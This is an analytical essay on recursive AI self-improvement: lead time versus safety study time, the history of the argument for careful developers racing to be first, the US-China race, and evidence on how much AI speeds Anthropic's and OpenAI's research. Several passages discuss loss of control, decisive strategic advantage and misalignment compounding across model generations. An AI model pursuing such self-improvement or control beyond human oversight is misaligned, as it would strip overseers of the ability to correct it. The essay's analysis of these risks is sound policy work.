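# Building a self-improving AI before others do: lead time, racing and the room for careful research

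## The self-improvement loop and the timing problem

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build the next one. It is called "full" when no human takes part. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that once machines could do this kind of design better than people, they would improve faster and faster, in an "intelligence explosion". For most of the time since, nobody had a machine that could do a useful share of the work. Several companies now do, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

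OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models for AI research every day, and both say that full self-improvement would be dangerous. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get there safely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to try (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). A company that wants to examine such a system carefully before relying on it needs weeks or months to do so, while its competitors keep working.

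### How a company builds a model

A current AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large collection of numbers. In pre-training, a program adjusts those numbers over weeks or months, on many thousands of chips, until the network becomes good at predicting text. Next comes post-training, which Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as the stage "in which we steer how the model behaves". Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score.

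These long runs need chips and electricity more than people, who do much of their work before and after. A researcher has an idea, such as a better way to filter out bad training data, and an engineer writes the code. They try it first on a small model, because a full-sized run costs too much to risk on an untested idea. Someone then reads the results and decides whether to include the idea in the next large run. Others write the evaluations (the tests researchers use to judge a model), maintain the machinery, or look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these points can hold up everything else.

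To work out where a model can replace a person, OpenAI used a list from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The list divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI used these phases to sort the output of its coding agents, which are models that run code and use other tools by themselves over many steps. Between January and August 2026, the output grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure dominated at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning is still a very small share of the output.

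Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws a similar boundary. Claude can usually work out the method once a person supplies a goal, but it is much worse at choosing the goal. In one of the company's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this work would normally take two to three days.

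Automating one step does not speed up the whole process by the same amount, because the steps that have not got faster limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when its agents began to produce more code than its staff could comfortably review. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles are removed.

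### Assistance, supervised research and full self-improvement

It helps to separate three stages, which differ in who holds the task.

In the assistance stage, a researcher runs the self-improvement loop and gives parts of the work to an AI. Anthropic's staff worked this way from about 2023, first asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting the answers into a text editor. Later they did the same with agents that could edit whole files.

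In supervised research, a person sets the question and the measure of success, and the AI system does the rest. In an experiment of this kind, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share what they found. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal that the company says it reached in September 2026, also does supervised research. It carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants by March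 2028 would set its own research questions and need less human input, though OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision.

In full recursive self-improvement, the AI system builds its successor alone. None of these companies claims to have reached this.

The border between supervised research and full self-improvement is blurry. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei imagines models that build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding", but a company could lose one before the other. It could still have a person approve each step long after that person had stopped understanding what the steps were for.

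Companies also use "recursive self-improvement" for different stages. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Later in the same year, Anthropic's chief executive called it "a broad spectrum of activities", which at the near end includes tasks as mundane as writing code to filter data. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the same split across the industry, with some developers counting any contribution by AI to the next model and others counting only full autonomy. Elon Musk said in March that "every successive model is built by the one before it" at his company xAI, but acknowledged that the process was not yet fully automatic. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI prefers the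 term "humanist superintelligence" and disclaims high degrees of autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Amodei (2026) was using the broad sense when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, so he was not contradicting his company's statement that it had yet to arrive. It helps to check which sense a headline is using, because the broad sense describes ordinary practice, while nobody is known to have achieved recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense.

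### Why outsiders would probably not see it

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a company can benefit from a model without selling it. Internal use means running a model inside the company that made it, including on AI research, before any public release or without one. In the self-improvement loop, a model does AI research that yields a better model, which then takes over the research. The first system able to keep this loop going would probably do so in internal use.

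The loop needs the company's code, the records of its earlier experiments, the previous model and a very large number of chips, and a frontier developer has all of these in-house. Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power would largely determine the pace of full self-improvement, so few organizations would be able to run the loop. The developer also has the new model first. Customers have to wait for release tests and product work, but the research team may be able to use the model without waiting.

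Even a well-informed outsider could only guess, after the fact, when OpenAI's staff began using GPT-6 Astra, the model that the company released at the start of September 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that it had been running training experiments on Astra-class models in July. The blogger Willison (2026) noticed in one of the company's charts that the median researcher's daily spending on agents had risen from roughly $150 in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess, which may be wrong, was that staff had got access to Astra in late July, some weeks before customers did.

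Public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure what a model can do, but Anthropic points out that they cannot show how much a model speeds up the development of the next one. That takes evidence from inside a company, and the evidence here covers only Anthropic, which volunteered to be assessed. In October 2026 it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A METR report in November found that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds the researchers' estimate that AI's growing role in research could explain some 80% of the acceleration.

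According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now wants the law to require frontier developers to assess a new model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, not only when they release it.

### The study-time inequality

A developer's lead is how long a rival needs to reach the developer's present capability. Study time is the time needed to examine, test and secure a new system before anyone relies on it or uses it to build the next. This work includes ordinary security, such as preventing theft of the model, and alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

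Write L for the lead and S for the study time. A developer can afford careful study without outside help only if

S < L

When this holds, the developer finishes its study and is still ahead by L − S. Otherwise, a rival who skips the study reaches the same capability first. The leader's caution then changes who is in front, but somebody still builds on a system that nobody has studied. Anthropic likewise says that a pause by a single company could happen immediately but would mostly change who the front-runner is.

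Suppose company A is 90 days ahead of company B. A finishes a new model and holds it back for 42 days of study, while B carries on at its usual speed. This cuts A's lead to 48 days, and doing the same with its next model cuts it to 6. A third round of study would put A 36 days behind, unless it had gained ground in between. If the first model had needed 120 days of study, A would have finished that round 30 days behind. But if a law or an agreement makes B wait 42 days whenever A does, A's lead stays at 90 days through any number of rounds. In the inequality, "outside help" means something that slows the rival too.

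The 90 days are made up, but in November 2026 Anthropic said that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (42 days), until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial". Anthropic was delaying the start of a training run, whereas company A holds back a finished model. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of 14 days after training, during which it will not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei would like a rule that starts every frontier developer at 60 to 90 days.

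A company can easily cheat with the inequality by declaring that S is small. S is the time that adequate study needs, which may be much longer than the time a company chooses to spend. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, makes this complaint about the 14 days. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop the technology. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, so they would delay what he expects to be a catastrophe by less than three months. The arithmetic holds even if he is wrong about the catastrophe. A 14-day wait fits inside almost any lead, but that doesn't show that 14 days is enough for adequate study.

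A developer is racing when it builds AI as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work, and pacing when it deliberately holds capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training; companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Fist and Khan, who write on American AI policy, describe the frontier companies as racing to automate AI development while growing more worried about what happens if they succeed. More than 1,300 employees of those companies have signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed for pacing.

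The example with companies A and B assumes that each day of study uses up one day of lead. The actual loss could be smaller, because a company that holds back one model can keep working on others. When OpenAI put new restrictions on work with Astra in August 2026, the computing power it gave to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Its researchers moved to other models, and their extra use of those models offset about 85% of the drop.

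The loss of lead time could also be much larger, because a new frontier model may be the best research tool its developer has. A carmaker that spends six more weeks on crash tests loses six weeks of sales, but it doesn't lose a tool for designing next year's car. A developer that sets a new model aside for study also gives up the faster research the model would have made possible, while a rival with a similar model can put it to work at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the Associated Press that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people. L can therefore shrink by more than a day for each day of study. At the extreme, the rival could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

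S may be growing at the same time, since more capable systems can be harder to monitor, as OpenAI acknowledges. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, but an AI system with a fault that its makers missed may already have helped to build its successor. Anthropic describes one possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds from each generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

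## Why a developer would want to be first

Careful study uses up a company's lead, so a company that cares about safety might do better to stay out of the business altogether. Yet people worried about dangerous AI founded several of the companies that now build it. They have usually relied on some version of this argument:

1. Somebody will build a self-improving AI system, whatever any one group decides.
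2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large advantage over everyone else.
3. It is better for a careful developer to have that advantage than a careless one.
4. Careful developers should therefore hurry.

In terms of the inequality S < L, the plan is to build up L now and spend it on S later. Few people state the argument this bluntly, and Amodei rejects its last line. The idea is as old as the subject, though its first versions were about outrunning a danger other than a rival developer.

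### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good had spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes with some of the first electronic computers. Barrat suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good hoped a much cleverer machine would rescue people from the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. On this reading, Good wanted the machine early because those dangers already existed.

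Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often leave out when they quote him. So he was counting on the machine to explain its own safety measures once it existed. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, thought this missed the most disturbing part. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

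Good, who made the first case for hurrying, eventually changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for a computing award. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" in his original argument should be replaced by "extinction", and that because of international competition people could not stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death. The remarks are a couple of sentences in a playful document, and Good gave no argument for them.

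Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the next version of this argument on New Year's Day 2000, when he announced *The Plan to Singularity* in an email titled *SITE*. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a system that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent. He wanted to do this before nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) arrived, because he considered it the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", he wrote. He hoped that open-source development would set off an AI industry, and he gave 2010 as the target date.

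That July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official purpose until 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A friendly AI, in this sense, has benevolent motives that stay the same however often it rewrites itself. By September he had marked large parts of the old plan obsolete. He now thought the danger was an AI whose builders had not made it friendly, and the remedy was for someone to build a friendly one first.

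Yudkowsky also favored building a friendly AI first over regulation because he thought that raising a hundred million dollars for one good project, though hard, would be vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world. But making a self-improving system reliably friendly may well take longer than making one that merely works. If so, a group that insists on solving friendliness before it starts on making the system work will probably lose to a group that doesn't.

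The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim about first-mover advantage its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI would improve once it was about as capable as people. If the climb from there took days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months would probably finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the climb together. (Whether real leads grow or shrink is a matter for evidence, and it has its own complications.)

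Bostrom described a "race dynamic", in which each project fears that another will overtake it and so puts less effort into safety. A project needs a comfortable lead to slow down near the end without being overtaken. Bostrom did not conclude that careful projects should race, and he favoured collaboration between projects, partly because it would take away the reason to rush.

### How companies adopted the argument

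OpenAI was founded in response to Google. In an interview around its launch in 2015, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI could focus on what was best for humanity because it was not a for-profit company "like a Google". He expected its systems to surpass human intelligence one day, but said that everyone would be able to use them, instead of "just Google". His co-founder Elon Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few.

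Three years later, OpenAI adopted a charter on its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any real influence over AGI's effects, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

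If what matters is that a careful developer wins, it should not matter which one, and OpenAI's charter accordingly promises to help a value-aligned rival that is close to succeeding first. When the runner-up starts helping the leader, the leader also immediately gains time for study, as long as no careless developer is close behind. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and whether its chances had passed one half, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Two companies that are level can each decide that the other has not yet pulled ahead, and keep competing.

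OpenAI's public statements of the promise weakened over time. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) still cited the clause, summarising it as a commitment to help other organisations advance safety instead of racing with them late in development. Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles* and says only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause, in June 2026, so OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

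By April 2026, Altman was describing the problem differently. He wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people "do crazy things", and that the only solution he could see was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This would remove the winner's advantage, so it would matter less whether the winner was careful.

Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) The company said at its launch that it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would insulate safety and technical progress from short-term commercial pressure. It also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A company with no products can delay a model without disappointing customers,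 but its rivals keep improving theirs, so insulation from the market doesn't protect its lead.

Amodei also worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He thinks that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to build at the frontier and make safety something companies compete over, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and good practices attract staff whom rivals also want.

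When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is his own recollection, and he has good reason to remember the successes. In a better-documented case, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI then matched the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment but reports that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised. One company's example can therefore get another to make the same promise, but getting either to keep it in full is harder.

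Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, setting an example does not justify pushing the frontier forward. He also argues that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and he thinks the standard everyone is supposedly racing to reach is still far too low.

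### Does it follow that careful developers should hurry?

The claim that somebody will build a self-improving AI anyway is more plausible now than it was in 2000, when nobody had a system that could do useful AI research. In 2020 Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum surveyed AGI projects and found 72 in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use this count to argue that someone will probably gamble. But most of those 72 could never afford a frontier training run. The relevant count is of groups that could build such an AI without help from the leaders, and it is much smaller.

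Whether a race is inevitable depends partly on what careful developers do. A developer who joins because a race seems inevitable makes it slightly more likely by training researchers, attracting investors and giving the other entrants another competitor to fear. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* warns that popularising the idea of an arms race too openly could also speed one up. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later debate about Yudkowsky's strategy, one participant sees a strong case that publicising the dangers of AI brought powerful AI closer, though it also helped to build the field of alignment.

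OpenAI and Anthropic both set the pace, so it is hard to believe the usual reply that adding or removing one company makes little difference, though that may be true of the tenth entrant. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a race between the two companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

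The companies' history also casts doubt on the idea that a careful developer can recognise itself. OpenAI's founders set out to do better than Google, and then some of OpenAI's people left to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, again with safety as the selling point. Each time, people who thought of themselves as the careful ones added a competitor. They can't all have been right that they were the most careful, and an outsider had no good way to tell which of them was. A defender could say that carefulness is a matter of degree, and that a field in which every entrant at least claims to care about safety is better than one in which nobody does. That seems to me a fair defence of having such companies, but it hardly shows that any of them should go faster.

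Being first may also be worth less than the argument assumes. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. And an advantage is useful only if the developer can control its system. If nobody knows how to do that, there is little benefit in a careful developer winning instead of a careless one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

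A little arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on this. Let q be the chance that the careful developer finishes first, c the chance of disaster if it does, and r the chance of disaster if its careless rival does. Then

total risk = q × c + (1 − q) × r

Suppose that at a steady pace the careful developer has a 30% chance of winning, with a 5% risk of disaster if it wins and a 30% risk if its rival does. The total risk is 1.5% + 21%, or 22.5%. Now suppose that hurrying doubles its chance of winning to 60% but leaves less time for study, which raises its own risk to 15%. The total becomes 9% + 12%, or 21%, so hurrying is slightly safer. But if the rival responds by taking less care too, and its risk rises from 30% to 40%, the total is 25%, and everybody would have been safer if the careful developer had kept to its steady pace.

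The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Hurrying helps only if it leaves c well below r and the rival doesn't react much. If c and r are equal because nobody can control the system, q drops out of the sum and it makes no difference who wins. The argument for hurrying is strongest for a developer that has already solved most of the safety problem and only needs to build the system in time, but no company claims to be in that position.

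In her 2023 Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubted that AI fits the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe arms races. In that dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. Grace instead imagined a crowd standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everybody, including themselves, so walking can be the best choice even for a selfish person. Whether it is depends on factors such as how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond.

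People act on the payoffs they believe in. A developer who thinks the danger is small will race, and so may one who expects a rival to race anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Grace's point therefore undercuts the excuse that rational self-interest leaves developers no choice, but it doesn't show that they will slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree with her about the stakes. He wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious they are.

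### When the rival is another country

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. American officials often cite the race with China as a reason not to slow the race between companies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI.

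Rendall and colleagues argue that a race with China would expose the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race. It could also provoke a war, because a country that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to attack first. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, but think it more likely if the other side's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious flashpoint. Finally, even a country that won the race could lose control to the AI it had built. Bessent's remark addresses only the first danger.

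They also question whether China is racing at all, since in public, at least, it does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it thought only the race mattered. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

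This is a good reason to distrust confident talk about Beijing's intentions, but it doesn't fully answer Bessent. He was predicting what China would do if the United States stopped, and what China does today, while it is behind, is weak evidence of that. Public statements are even weaker evidence, since a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues accept that China could feel compelled to race if it came to believe the American story, so on their account Bessent's warning could help bring about the race he predicted.

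Amodei shares part of Bessent's worry. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is one of his reasons for thinking a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would, then China is the real obstacle and the problem is diplomacy and verification. If he would not, he would have to defend his case on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can make it safe.

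### What a winner would do with the lead

The argument for hurrying assumes that a careful developer would slow down once it got ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated this assumption explicitly in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly so that it could "cash in" some of a healthy lead to get safety right, for instance by putting extra work into alignment during the intelligence explosion. He argued that the United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

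Rendall and colleagues find that this plan relies on several unstated assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A company faces a smaller version of this last problem. The charter's promise was easy to make while AGI was far off. Managers may sincerely plan to spend the lead on safety, but when the time comes they will have investors to satisfy, the fastest research tool, and a rival a few months behind.

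A developer with a lead would have plenty of research to do. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the lead runs out while the developer does this research, and the other developers then reach the same point without having done it.

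The leader could prevent some of that by sharing what it has learned. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its solutions to alignment. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is a narrower kind of sharing than Altman's. A method for keeping a system under control helps every country that builds one, whereas sharing the system itself would also give every rival the research tool that produced the lead. The two are not always easy to separate, because a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

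The other possibility is to stop anyone else from finishing. *The Plan to Singularity* came close to this in 2000, when it defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". A winner with that much power could protect humanity from careless developers, but it could also rule humanity. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a winner that relied on blocking its rivals would have to monitor more and more of the world's computers, perhaps indefinitely.

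## How much of AI research AI now does

A developer deciding how much of its lead to use for careful research needs to know how close AI is to improving itself without people. Nobody has a direct measure of this, so companies and outside evaluators track things that should correlate with it, such as lines of code, finished tasks, staff opinions and benchmark scores. Depending on the measure, they find that AI makes Anthropic anywhere from slightly faster to 12 times faster.

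### Code and the people who write it

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its Claude Code agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the code also does work that people would not otherwise have done. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to that work for four years, so the fixes did not put its research four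 years ahead.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated how much more a researcher gets done if agents have multiplied the amount of code by eight. Every standard economic model he tried gave a multiplier above two. But he assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that agents' code is no wordier than people's, and others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about quality either, though many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now.

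Anthropic also polled 130 people in its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic as well off as if it had no AI but its technical staff did all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

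By October the estimates had tripled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

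METR had already made similar complaints in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it objected to the size of the staff survey and the way Anthropic had framed it (METR, 2026). METR also runs such surveys itself, and in describing one of them it called the method useful but flawed, chiefly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

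### Doing a task and choosing one

Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on self-reports. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve 4×. In the experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, two people spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

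In both cases people had decided beforehand what counted as success. Anthropic tried to measure judgement separately. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed different models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, if one trusts Claude as the judge.

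Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to the whole research job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own questions. Still, the agents failed at deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good, which is also where Anthropic finds its models weakest.

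OpenAI's evidence fits this too. When it announced in September that it had its "automated research intern", people had still needed to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. The figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks by themselves. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as showing a flat trend. His reading is consistent with the steep gains on public benchmarks, because somebody has already specified the tasks in a benchmark.

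According to Anthropic's own automation index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A person still supervises this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the index.

Even if the 26% is right, it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is moving. If the index measures shares of working time, and Claude does its 26% instantly while everything else takes as long as before, the work takes 74% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%. That agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn, that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people.

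### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

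The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR, drawing also on the interviews and internal data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The estimate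 could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before. The unreleased models weaken that reading. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and the newest data raised the estimate from 1.7, which the company published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

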